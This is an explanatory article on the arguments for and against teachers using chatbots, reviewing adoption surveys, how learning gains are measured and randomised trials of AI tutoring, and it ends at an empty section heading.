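# Arguments for and against teachers using chatbots as teaching tools

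## What teachers adopt, and how a learning gain is measured

A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation, built on a language model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar examples. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers at every level have had to decide whether such programs have a place in their own teaching. Supporters hold that a chatbot can give each student individual help and hand teachers back some of their time. Critics reply that students come to lean on it, that teachers lose skills they stop practising, and that somebody has to check what it produces. Plenty of teachers hold both views at once. Gaines (2026), in *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, reported on a poll by NPR and Ipsos in which many teachers used AI to save time while a majority worried that it made it harder for students to learn to think for themselves.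 (K-12 is American shorthand for the school years from kindergarten to about age 18.)

Supporters and critics often argue about different things, partly because "using AI in teaching" covers several different practices, and partly because a student who hands in better work with a chatbot may not have learned more.

### Three uses

Adoption here means a teacher's decision to use a chatbot in teaching, whether students talk to it or only the teacher does. It takes three main forms.

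A teacher can direct students' work with a chatbot, for example by having a class practise algebra with a program that comments on each step, or answer its questions about a chapter before a discussion. A teacher can also use a chatbot without students, to draft a lesson plan, write a quiz, or rewrite a text for weaker readers. The students then see only what the teacher decides to pass on. A chatbot can also summarise which students are falling behind and draft feedback on their essays, which the teacher edits and sends.

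Some arguments apply more to one of these uses than another. The worry that students will stop thinking for themselves applies mainly to classes that work with a chatbot directly, while the worry that teachers will forget how to plan a lesson applies to preparation. A trial in which teachers planned faster with a chatbot cannot settle whether fourteen-year-olds should practise fractions with it. Students who use ChatGPT at home without a teacher's involvement do not count as adoption by teachers, though surveys seldom distinguish the two.

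All three uses rely on a language model, which is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of books, web pages and code. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. When a student types a message, the model processes the whole conversation so far, assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Recent models write out their working first, which has made them far more reliable at school mathematics.

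This is why a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can respond to the exact sentence a student wrote and explain the same idea five different ways. It is also why a chatbot can present a wrong step as fluently as a right one, and beginners are poorly equipped to notice the error.

The further training rewards replies that people find helpful, whether or not they teach, and most people who type in a maths problem want the solution. A general-purpose chatbot, meaning one that nobody has set up for teaching, therefore normally gives a full answer when asked. A tutoring chatbot is one that its makers have instructed or trained to teach, for example by giving hints before answers. Often the underlying model is the same, and the developer adds hidden instructions before the student's first message. These tell the model to ask what the student has tried, to hold back the final answer, and perhaps to watch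 for mistakes that a teacher has listed for that exercise. Some developers also retrain the model itself, as Google did with LearnLM.

### From ChatGPT to the classroom

Schools first encountered general-purpose chatbots, and some tried to block them. New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on its networks in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. In March 2023 Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, introduced Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and included tools for teachers. In 2025 the makers of general-purpose chatbots added teaching modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. Students can now use the same product as a general-purpose chatbot or a tutor by changing a setting.

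Teachers adopted AI more slowly than the headlines of 2023 suggested. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, from the research institute RAND, found that 18% of American teachers were using AI for teaching in autumn 2023 and another 15% had tried it. RAND's definition of AI included adaptive learning platforms with no chatbot, so the share using chatbots was smaller. Writing about the same survey a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, Prothero (2024) stressed that most teachers were not using AI for teaching. RAND's *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* found that a quarter of English, maths and science teachers used it to plan or teach over the full school year. By 2025 the figure for teachers of core subjects had reached 53%, according to RAND data reported by eSchool News (2026).

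In the United States the growth then seems to have stopped. *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* (Ash) reported Gallup's finding that six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for their work in the 2024–25 school year, and that 32% used one at least weekly. In October 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) put the share of educators who had used AI over the previous year at 59%. In late November, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported that the EdWeek Research Center had also found use holding steady for a year. In Britain, by contrast, *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (Tes, 2026) described a sharp rise in use, alongside rapidly fading enthusiasm.

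These percentages depend heavily on who asks and how. For the school year in which Gallup counted six in ten, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, counted 85% of teachers, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reported about 80%, based on YouGov data from August 2026. A survey that asks about any use of AI during the year will count many teachers who would say they don't teach with it. The weekly figure is probably a better measure of routine use.

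In the Gallup survey that Ash described, the most common tasks were preparing to teach, which 37% of teachers did with AI at least monthly, making worksheets or activities (33%), and adapting materials to students' needs (28%). An American teacher who reports using AI has therefore most likely had a chatbot help write a worksheet. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that, in a Gallup survey of 2,069 public-school teachers in February and March 2026, 18% had formal guidance on AI from their administrators and 34% had no guidance of any sort. On grading and feedback, 58% had no guidance.

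Students' use of chatbots has meanwhile risen steeply. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024, and that 54% used any chatbot for it in 2025 (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026). The change of question from ChatGPT to any chatbot explains some of the last increase. The 2025 survey covered 1,458 teenagers and their parents in September and October (Angelo, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, 2026). RAND, which asked about homework and included college students, found a rise from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December (eSchool News, March 2026). Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) put the figure at 70%, based on a survey of 1,017 teenagers in April and May 2026. Diliberti's *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do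 the Same* (2026) found that use was still rising fast and that there was an income gap.

Very little of this use comes from teachers adopting chatbots. In K-12 Dive's breakdown of RAND's figures, the share of high-school students using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% between May and December 2025, while 7% of high-school students said their school permitted it. Permission may have spread since, because a third of the teenagers Common Sense Media surveyed in spring 2026 said they were allowed to use AI and understood the rules. About 70% of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini and 14% used tutors such as Khanmigo, so roughly one in ten of all the teenagers had used a tutoring chatbot.

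### Performance, learning and the unassisted test

Whether these uses of chatbots benefit students depends on whether one measures performance or learning. Performance is how well a student does a task while help is available, and learning is a lasting change in what the student knows or can do without help. A chatbot that writes a flawless paragraph for a student immediately raises the student's performance, but the student's own ability to write paragraphs may improve, stay the same or decline.

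Performance and learning can move in opposite directions. Memory researchers, above all Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles in practice that lower students' scores during the session but improve what they retain afterwards. A tool that removes these obstacles can raise scores during practice and reduce retention. Experiments on AI fit this distinction reasonably well. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found that AI tools raised students' scores on maths practice, programming projects and writing tasks while they had access, but that results were mixed once the tools were removed.

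This research usually measures learning with an unassisted test, which students take without a chatbot. The learning gain is the difference in scores between students who had access to a chatbot beforehand and comparable students who did not.

Students who choose to use a tutoring chatbot may be keener or more desperate than their classmates, and either could explain a difference in their marks. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random and comparing the students who get it with a control group who do not. With enough students, the two groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and help at home, and even in ways nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool. When random assignment is not possible, researchers sometimes run a quasi-experiment, in which they choose a comparison group as similar as possible and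 adjust statistically for the remaining differences. This can work well, but it leaves more room for doubt.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so a gain of four marks means little by itself. Researchers therefore divide the gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and an SD of 20, about two thirds of students score between 40 and 80.

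In a hypothetical trial, half the students practise with a general-purpose chatbot and half without one. A week later, they all sit the same exam unaided.

| | Chatbot group | Control group | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with chatbot available to the first group | 80 | 60 | +20 points | +1.0 SD |
| Exam, with no chatbot for anyone | 56 | 60 | −4 points | −0.2 SD |

The effect on practice is (80 − 60) / 20 = +1.0 SD, which is very large. The average student with a chatbot did better than about 84% of the control group. The effect on the exam is (56 − 60) / 20 = −0.2 SD, which puts the average chatbot student below about 58% of the control group. Practice scores measure performance and exam scores measure learning, so a researcher who stopped after the practice session would mistakenly report a large learning gain.

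Only comparing the two groups' exam scores shows that the chatbot students learned less than they would have without it. Their 24-point drop between practice and exam doesn't measure lost learning, because the practice score didn't measure what they could do on their own. Comparing their exam score with an earlier test wouldn't reveal the loss either. If both groups had scored 40 before the practice began, the chatbot students would have improved by 16 points and could truthfully report that they had learned a lot, but the control students would have improved by 20.

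### Being offered a tool and using it

Schools can't make students use the tools they offer, and trials report smaller effects when some students don't use them. Suppose, again with an SD of 20, that a school offers a tutoring chatbot to 100 students chosen by lot. Forty use it regularly and each gains 5 points on the exam, or 0.25 SD. The other sixty never log in and gain nothing. The average gain across all 100 students is 40 × 5 / 100 = 2 points, or 0.1 SD.

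Offering students the chatbot has an effect of 0.1 SD, and using it has an effect of 0.25 SD among those who used it. The first is called the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the share of students who took up the offer gives the second (0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25), provided the offer had no effect on students who ignored it. A head teacher deciding whether to buy licences needs the smaller number, because the school also pays for the 60% of students who don't use them, while a student deciding whether logging in is worth the effort needs the larger one.

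Comparing the forty users directly with the sixty non-users loses the benefit of the lottery. If the forty were more diligent students who would have scored 66 without a chatbot, against 56 for the rest, the comparison would show a 10-point advantage even if the chatbot had no effect.

Chatbot use in the control group can also distort the measured effect. If 20 of 100 control students use a similar chatbot on their own and gain the same 5 points, the control average rises by one point and the measured effect of the school's offer falls by half, to 0.05 SD. If they instead use a chatbot that does their homework for them and they learn less, the school's tool will look better than it would against students with no chatbot. Because 70% of American teenagers already use AI for schoolwork, a control group without chatbots is becoming hard to find outside a laboratory.

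### What the evidence consists of

The broadest attempt to collect the reliable studies comes from the AI Hub for Education at Stanford. In their March 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues found 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of 818, meaning evidence that can show the effect of the tool itself. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) added 32 from papers that appeared between October 2025 and June 2026, for a total of 52.

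Of the 868 papers that entered the collection in those months, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 185 of these from 1 to 3 on eight points, including whether the groups were similar at the start and whether the researchers measured outcomes in the same way for everyone. Any score of 1 ruled a paper out. Human readers then assessed the 81 that passed, and another 16 that had come in late, using a questionnaire based on the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's body for judging education research. Thirty-two papers passed this second review, about one in six of the trials and quasi-experiments.

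The reviewers acknowledge that they draw mainly on preprints, papers that researchers post before a journal has accepted them, so they may miss work that went straight to a journal. Their automatic screen may also have excluded a good study before any person saw it. Not all 52 studies test whether chatbots improve learning. Several of the original 20 do not concern chatbots. One tested smart glasses that showed teachers which students were struggling, and three appeared before ChatGPT existed. Two of the newer 32 tested apps for students' well-being or social confidence. Others gave every participant a chatbot and compared two versions, which can show which design is better but not whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

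Most of the evidence is about students using AI, with 42 papers on students and 12 on educators (two count in both groups). This fits poorly with the surveys, in which teachers mostly use AI to prepare. The evidence also comes largely from outside schools. In 25 of the 42 student papers, the participants were university students or other adults. Only five of the 42 were about students in American schools, up from none in March. Maths was the most common subject in the first batch of papers, and science and computing were the most common in the second.

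Many of the experiments were brief, some only a single session of 20 minutes or less, although others ran for a semester or a school year. When researchers retested students, they usually did so within about a week. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI produces long-term gains, which matters a good deal when the definition of learning requires it to last.

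Earlier trials mostly used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, many of the newer ones used GPT-4o, and a few used GPT-5. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but they would not necessarily improve the results. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes when it explains, which should help students who want an explanation, but it is also better at doing the whole assignment for students who want to avoid the work.

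### Why some averages are so large

Some meta-analyses, which pool many studies into one weighted average, report effects large enough to settle the debate if taken at face value. Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?*, combined 69 experimental studies and calculated an average improvement in academic performance of about 0.7 standard deviations (SD). Matthew Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, examined 747 randomised trials of education programmes and proposed calling any effect of 0.20 SD or more on achievement large.

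Deng and colleagues warned about studies that had not calculated beforehand how many students they needed, and about how studies assessed students afterwards. Joshua Weidlich, Dragan Gašević and colleagues (2025) were much more critical in *ChatGPT in Education: An Effect in Search of a Cause*. They checked the experiments behind the average for a precise account of what the chatbot and control groups each did, and for an outcome that validly reflects learning. Most of the experiments fell short.

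The easiest problem to see is the choice of outcome. If students may use the chatbot on the final task, the study measures their performance with it rather than what they learned. A meta-analysis that included both results from the invented trial above would average +1.0 and −0.2 and report a benefit of +0.4 SD, even though the chatbot's users did worse on the exam.

Vague descriptions of the two groups also make it hard to tell what caused a gain. In a typical classroom study, the chatbot arrives together with new activities, extra practice and an enthusiastic instructor, while the control group continues with its usual lectures, so any gain may come from the activities rather than the chatbot. In 1983 the psychologist Richard Clark made the same objection to studies of earlier teaching media, which he compared to the trucks that deliver groceries but don't affect anyone's nutrition. Defenders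 of such studies can fairly answer that teachers adopt the whole package, so it makes sense to test the whole package. But then the studies have to describe it clearly enough for another teacher to know what it included.

Small studies can also exaggerate learning gains. With 20 students in each group, luck alone commonly shifts the result by about 0.3 SD, and a difference must exceed roughly 0.6 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD and journals print mainly significant results, nearly every published positive effect will be above 0.6 SD, and averaging many of them will not lower the estimate. Statistical corrections exist, but they are unreliable when the studies also differ widely in what they did. The size of a gain in SDs also depends on how much the students' scores vary. A gain of 4 points is 0.2 SD in a mixed population with an SD of 20, but 0.5 SD in a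 selective class with an SD of 8.

Stanford's reviewers did not compute a pooled average to compare with 0.7. The two largest randomised trials on their list in which schoolchildren worked with a chatbot give some sense of the size of the effect. The LearnLM Team at Google and its partner Fab AI reported a gain of 0.26 SD among 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone who used Gemini's Guided Learning. Oreopoulos and colleagues found no overall improvement on a delayed test among 6,997 American pupils who practised maths with an AI tutor.

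## Tutoring: whether a chatbot can do what a human tutor does

The main argument for having students work with a chatbot starts from what human tutors achieve. It runs like this:

1. Students who work one-to-one with a tutor learn much more than students who only attend a class.
2. Tutors cost too much for schools to provide one for every student.
3. A chatbot can do the things that make tutoring work, at almost no cost per student.

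If all of this is true, a teacher who adopts a tutoring chatbot can give a whole class much of the benefit that a few families now get by paying for private tutors. Burns (2026) makes this case in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. She adds that students can ask a chatbot questions that would embarrass them in front of classmates, and that schools short of teachers have the most to gain. She also wants human teachers to keep working alongside the software.

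Hardly anyone disputes that one-to-one human tutoring is expensive. Giving each of 30 students three half-hour sessions a week takes 45 hours of a tutor's time a week, so a school would need more than one full-time tutor for every class. People disagree about how much tutoring helps and how much of it a chatbot can reproduce.

### How much human tutoring helps

The best-known figure for the effect of tutoring comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984) by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom reported that the average tutored student scored two standard deviations (sigmas) above the average student in an ordinary class, which is higher than about 98% of that class. He called this a problem because no school system could afford to tutor every student, and he challenged researchers to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well. Papers on AI tutoring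 still cite the figure regularly.

The evidence for Bloom's two-SD tutoring effect was thin. Bloom relied on experiments by two doctoral students, in which children studied probability or cartography for about three weeks and then took a test on that material. A test that covers only what the tutors have just taught will show a larger effect than a general exam. The tutored children also took regular short tests and went back over their mistakes, which the ordinary classes did not do. Bloom found that this routine, known as mastery learning, raised scores by about one SD even in a class of 30 without tutors, so perhaps half of the effect had little to do with one-to-one attention.

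Later reviews found much smaller effects. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled randomised trials of tutoring for schoolchildren and calculated an average effect of 0.37 SD in 2020, which they revised to 0.29 SD in the version published in 2024. Programmes that relied on volunteers had an effect of about 0.2 SD, less than programmes that employed teachers. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024) collected 265 trials. In the trials most like a large American programme judged by standardised tests, the effect was a third to a half as large as in the full set.

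An effect of 0.3 SD still counts as large by Kraft's benchmark for education programmes, and it moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. So the premise holds, but the gain is about a seventh of the one Bloom reported, which lowers the standard a chatbot has to meet. Tutoring programmes also usually add teaching time, so some of the 0.3 SD comes from the extra hours, regardless of who teaches them.

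### What a tutor does, step by step

When a student writes that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, a good tutor first diagnoses the error, which is that the student added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. The tutor then prompts the student instead of correcting the sum, perhaps by asking whether 2/7 is bigger or smaller than 1/3. It is smaller, even though the student added 1/4 to 1/3. If the student can't compare the two fractions, the tutor adapts by trying an easier case, such as 1/2 + 1/2, where the same method gives 2/4 instead of 1. Finally, the tutor checks the student's understanding by setting a new sum, such as 2/5 + 1/3, and letting the student work on it without help.

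Some of what a tutor does would not show up in a transcript. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) mentions encouraging a student to try again and slowing them down before a mistake becomes frustrating. A tutor also remembers last week's session, and students tend to turn up because someone is expecting them.

Computers could perform parts of this routine long before ChatGPT. Programmers of "intelligent tutoring systems" wrote rules for the mistakes they expected students to make and a response to each. Burns cites reviews in which such systems matched human tutors. They coped badly with anything the programmers had not anticipated, whereas a language model can reply to whatever the student types.

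Prompting is the step chatbots do best. They are less dependable at diagnosis, and developers often help them with it. On the British maths platform Eedi, every wrong option in a multiple-choice question corresponds to a named misconception, which the software passes to the chatbot along with the student's answer. Adapting and checking are harder still, because a chatbot normally waits for a question. A student who doesn't know what to ask gets little from it, and a student who says "I get it now" can leave before it checks their understanding.

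### Chatbots against a class and against a tutor

The most widely quoted trial is *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which followed 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard for two weeks. Each student learned one of two topics at home with a tutoring chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and the other in class, in random order. The class was a demanding comparison because students solved problems together while instructors gave feedback, which generally works better than lecturing.

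Students averaged 4.4 points on the test after a lesson with the chatbot and 3.6 after the class, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The median student improved more than twice as much between the tests before and after the lesson with the chatbot, and in less time, so extra practice cannot explain the result. Nobody vetted the chatbot's messages.

The teacher's contribution is harder to rule out as a cause of the gain. The designers wrote step-by-step solutions into the chatbot's instructions, so it did not have to work out the physics. Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, as KQED reported, and told it to have students try each problem before it revealed an answer. Students at home could also go at their own speed, while a class has to move on together. Well-made interactive exercises with the same solutions might have produced some of the same gain,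 but no group in the trial used them. The test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much students remembered later. Kestin and colleagues recommended the chatbot for students' first encounter with new material, which would leave class time for harder work. Their evidence supports that use better than replacing a human tutor, because no student in the trial had one.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which Google and Eedi compared a chatbot with human tutors. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The chatbot was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, those in the control group saw a pre-written hint about their misconception, and the others entered an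 online chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, and the students could not tell which they had.

| Share of students who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

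The bottom row comes closest to measuring learning, because it shows how students did on a new topic before they got any help. Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with human tutors, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really better. It is safer to conclude that students did about as well with LearnLM as with a human tutor.

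However, a qualified teacher read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. Researchers wrote in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* that the trial suggests AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own. The trial could not test this because every LearnLM session had a human supervisor. The setup was closer to Tutor CoPilot, a Stanford system that suggests replies to human tutors, than to a student using a chatbot alone.

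The tutors' edits are the best available evidence of what LearnLM lacked. The tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, and on review they found only five factual errors and nothing harmful, so a more accurate model would have had little to fix. Their most common reason for editing, in 44.3% of edits, was pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the student had understood or lost patience. One tutor imitated a typical student reply: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another fifth of the edits changed the tone or added a personal touch, such as greeting a student the tutor had helped before. LearnLM could not recognise returning students because it had no record of earlier sessions. Of the four steps, the platform did the diagnosis, LearnLM did most of the prompting, and the tutors did much of the adapting.

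Supervision also limits how much money a chatbot can save. If a teacher has to approve every message, the school still pays for the teacher, and saves only to the extent that one teacher can run several conversations at once. In the LearnLM trial, 14 of the 17 tutors (82.4%) named running several conversations at once as the tool's most useful feature. An informal test after the trial also suggested that tutors could do this, but the trial did not measure how many students each tutor could handle.

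Eedi has described the experiment as a small first study, not definitive proof. Eedi's *Launched* announced a second trial with Google DeepMind, with 1,525 students in ten schools over 12 weeks. Its four groups get ordinary practice materials, a human tutor, a chatbot with teaching instructions, or the same chatbot with information about the student's past work. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered the main outcome as the change in scores on STAR Maths, a standardised test that Eedi did not write. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December. The results should show whether the first trial's advantage lasts for a term and extends to an outside test. They will not show what an unsupervised chatbot achieves, because human tutors again review every message.

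### Extra hours, teachers and better practice

Chatbots have also produced gains in ordinary schools, where students usually got other support along with the chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. A lottery among interested first-year senior secondary students, typically 15 years old, decided who could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. Students sat in pairs at a computer and practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt, written to make Copilot act as a tutor, and walked around the room to keep them on task.

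The lottery winners scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test, which covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.24 SD higher on its English questions. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. These are impressive gains for six weeks, but the control group got no sessions, so the study compares up to 18 extra hours of teacher-supervised English practice with no extra practice. De Simone and colleagues note that an after-school programme in India raised Hindi scores by 0.23 SD over four and a half months using adaptive software with no language model, so extra time with decent materials can evidently achieve something similar without a chatbot.

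The Nigerian figure is also less certain than it looks, because only 64% of the lottery winners and 50% of the control group took the final test. The true effect is larger than reported if the missing control students were mostly weak, and smaller if they were mostly strong. De Simone and colleagues calculated bounds to allow for this, and the effect stayed above zero. When they left out the largest school, which supplied a third of the lottery winners, the estimate fell to 0.16 SD.

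They also estimated that each session attended was worth 0.031 SD and projected a gain of 2.2 SD for a student who attended for a whole school year. This projection multiplies 0.031 by 72 sessions. It reaches Bloom's two sigma by assuming that the seventy-second session would teach as much as the first, which a six-week trial cannot confirm.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which students used a chatbot during their normal maths lessons, so extra study time is unlikely to explain any difference in results. Google ran the trial with the non-profit Fab AI in 12 schools from October to December 2025. It involved 1,763 students, of whom 1,423 took the tests both before and after. Some of the 48 classrooms were randomly assigned to use Gemini's Guided Learning for half their weekly maths lessons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0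 Pro for the last three, after Google updated the app.

The Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini, a sensible precaution when a company tests its own product. Only about 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get answers out of the chatbot, and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

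Teachers played a large part in this. Before each lesson they set the objectives and wrote the prompts that students would type. They introduced the topic, put students in pairs with one typing and the other taking notes, led a discussion afterwards and summed up. In its report, Google describes the teachers' contribution as just as essential as Gemini's. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so the training does not explain the difference. But the control classes carried on as usual, so the trial cannot separate Gemini's effect from that of pair work and a clear lesson plan. This limitation matters less to a teacher deciding whether to copy the whole package than to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can replace a tutor.

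Reports on such trials often convert their results into years of schooling, which can mislead. The World Bank's method divides the gain by what students typically learn in a year, about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in the countries it covers. A gain of 0.31 SD then becomes 1.5 to 2 years, and Google's 0.258 SD becomes 1.2 to 1.7 years. These figures depend as much on how little students learn in an ordinary year as on how well the programme worked. Claims about cost use the same conversion. De Simone and colleagues calculated that every $100 bought 3.2 years of schooling, which implies about $50 to $60 per student for the six weeks. Copilot was free, but a school still had to pay for everything else the programme needed.

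*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, a tutoring platform that combines several language models, in English schools with students preparing for GCSE science exams, which pupils take at about 16. For four weeks, half the students did a 30-minute Medly activity each week, while the other half spent 30 minutes revising the same topic however they liked. Teachers ran the trials in their own classes. The Medly students scored 13.95 out of 35 on the final test and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD. The Medly students' advantage was 0.31 SD in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but the biology group was small and the differences between subjects are not statistically reliable.

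Here both groups were meant to get the same extra time, and in at least some classes the control students also had technology to revise with. Teachers from only six of the 39 teacher-run trials answered a survey about this, and they mentioned BBC Bitesize, other revision sites and printed materials. Medly added a choice of suitable questions, marking against the exam board's criteria and immediate feedback, and a student who revises alone may get none of these. The gain may therefore come mostly from well-organised exam practice, with conversation playing a minor part. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the last, and more dropped out of the control group than out of the Medly group. Software marked the answers, but class teachers then checked the marks and could change them, so their expectations could have affected the scores. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

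### What the chatbot adds by itself

To isolate a chatbot's contribution, researchers have to vary the chatbot and keep everything else the same. The largest trial in Taiwan did not vary the chatbot. In that trial, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All the students had the same lectures and the same tutoring chatbot, which held back answers until they had made a real effort. GPT-4o drafted the practice problems, and teaching assistants checked them.

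The two groups differed only in the order of their problems. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery of the topic from their code edits and their questions to the chatbot, then chose the difficulty of the next problem. A student who kept requesting the answer would be rated further from mastery than one who asked what a line of code did. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices.

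That figure is the difference between two versions of an AI tutor, though it is often described as the effect of having one. It is still directly relevant to the comparison with human tutors, because tutors adapt partly by choosing the next problem. The students with adaptive sequences completed no more problems than the others, but they spent longer on them and asked the chatbot better questions. A chatbot that only responds seems to leave out something valuable, some of which software can supply. The students had all volunteered for the course, as The Hechinger Report pointed out, so they may have been more willing than most to keep practising.

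Oreopoulos and colleagues came closer to isolating the chatbot's effect. In March 2026, more than 6,000 students in Tennessee practised maths on one platform with the same videos, questions and worked solutions, but only some had an AI tutor beside the exercise. After a mistake, students with the tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right, though they took longer and finished fewer questions. A week later the benefit was small. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question about material they had practised, a marginally significant difference. Students without that rule showed no clear gain from the tutor. A large effect would have been surprising after a single lesson, but the small benefit also suggests that ordinary educational software already provides much of what a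 tutoring chatbot offers, namely practice with instant correction.

The gain can look larger when the alternative is studying alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. All the students had an introductory text, Wikipedia and the college library's website, and a randomly chosen group also had ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 0.28 SD higher than the other students, and a week later it was still 0.21 SD ahead.

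Neither group had a teacher or human supervisor, and both had the same time limit, so the chatbot is the only plausible source of the gain. The gain is about the size of the average effect of human tutoring, but it was measured with a short test of one narrow topic, which tends to inflate effects, as it did for Bloom. Most students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The few who had it write their essay showed no clear advantage a week later, and Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkish schools found that unrestricted access could lower exam scores.

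Trials over a full term are rarer. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, engineering and maths classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Each instructor designed the AI for their own class and could revise it in response to students' comments. Students learned more with access to it, and the researchers excluded classes that allowed AI in exams. This is stronger evidence that the benefit can hold outside a laboratory, but it again concerns a chatbot combined with a teacher who decided how it should teach.

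Together, the trials support a weaker form of the claim that a chatbot can do what makes tutoring work. Students working alone do better when they can get patient explanations, and a chatbot can provide these at very little cost. In the one direct comparison with human tutors, humans still checked the chatbot's work. The chatbot added little where students already had good practice software.

### Who gains most

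In Sierra Leone, the students who were already good at maths benefited most from Guided Learning, although part of the argument's appeal is that students who cannot afford a tutor would benefit most. The benefit rose by 0.195 SD for every SD higher a student scored on the first test. If the relationship is linear, a student one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The Nigerian programme also helped stronger students more than weaker ones, and students from better-off homes more than poorer students, some of whom had hardly used a computer before.

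The results from richer countries are more encouraging. In Taipei, beginners gained 0.215 SD from the adaptive sequence, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. In the GCSE trials, students eligible for free school meals gained about as much from Medly as other students, though there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference. The Taiwanese algorithm gave beginners problems that suited them, whereas a chatbot that relies on students to ask good questions favours those who can.

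Google suspects that low motivation, unfamiliarity with computers and poor reading hold weaker students back, and says that improving the model's accuracy or explanations will not fix this without changes to how it is used in lessons. Reading is a basic problem because these chatbots taught mostly through written text. A human tutor who sees that a child is struggling to read a question can read it aloud.

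## Access and use: whether students take up the help

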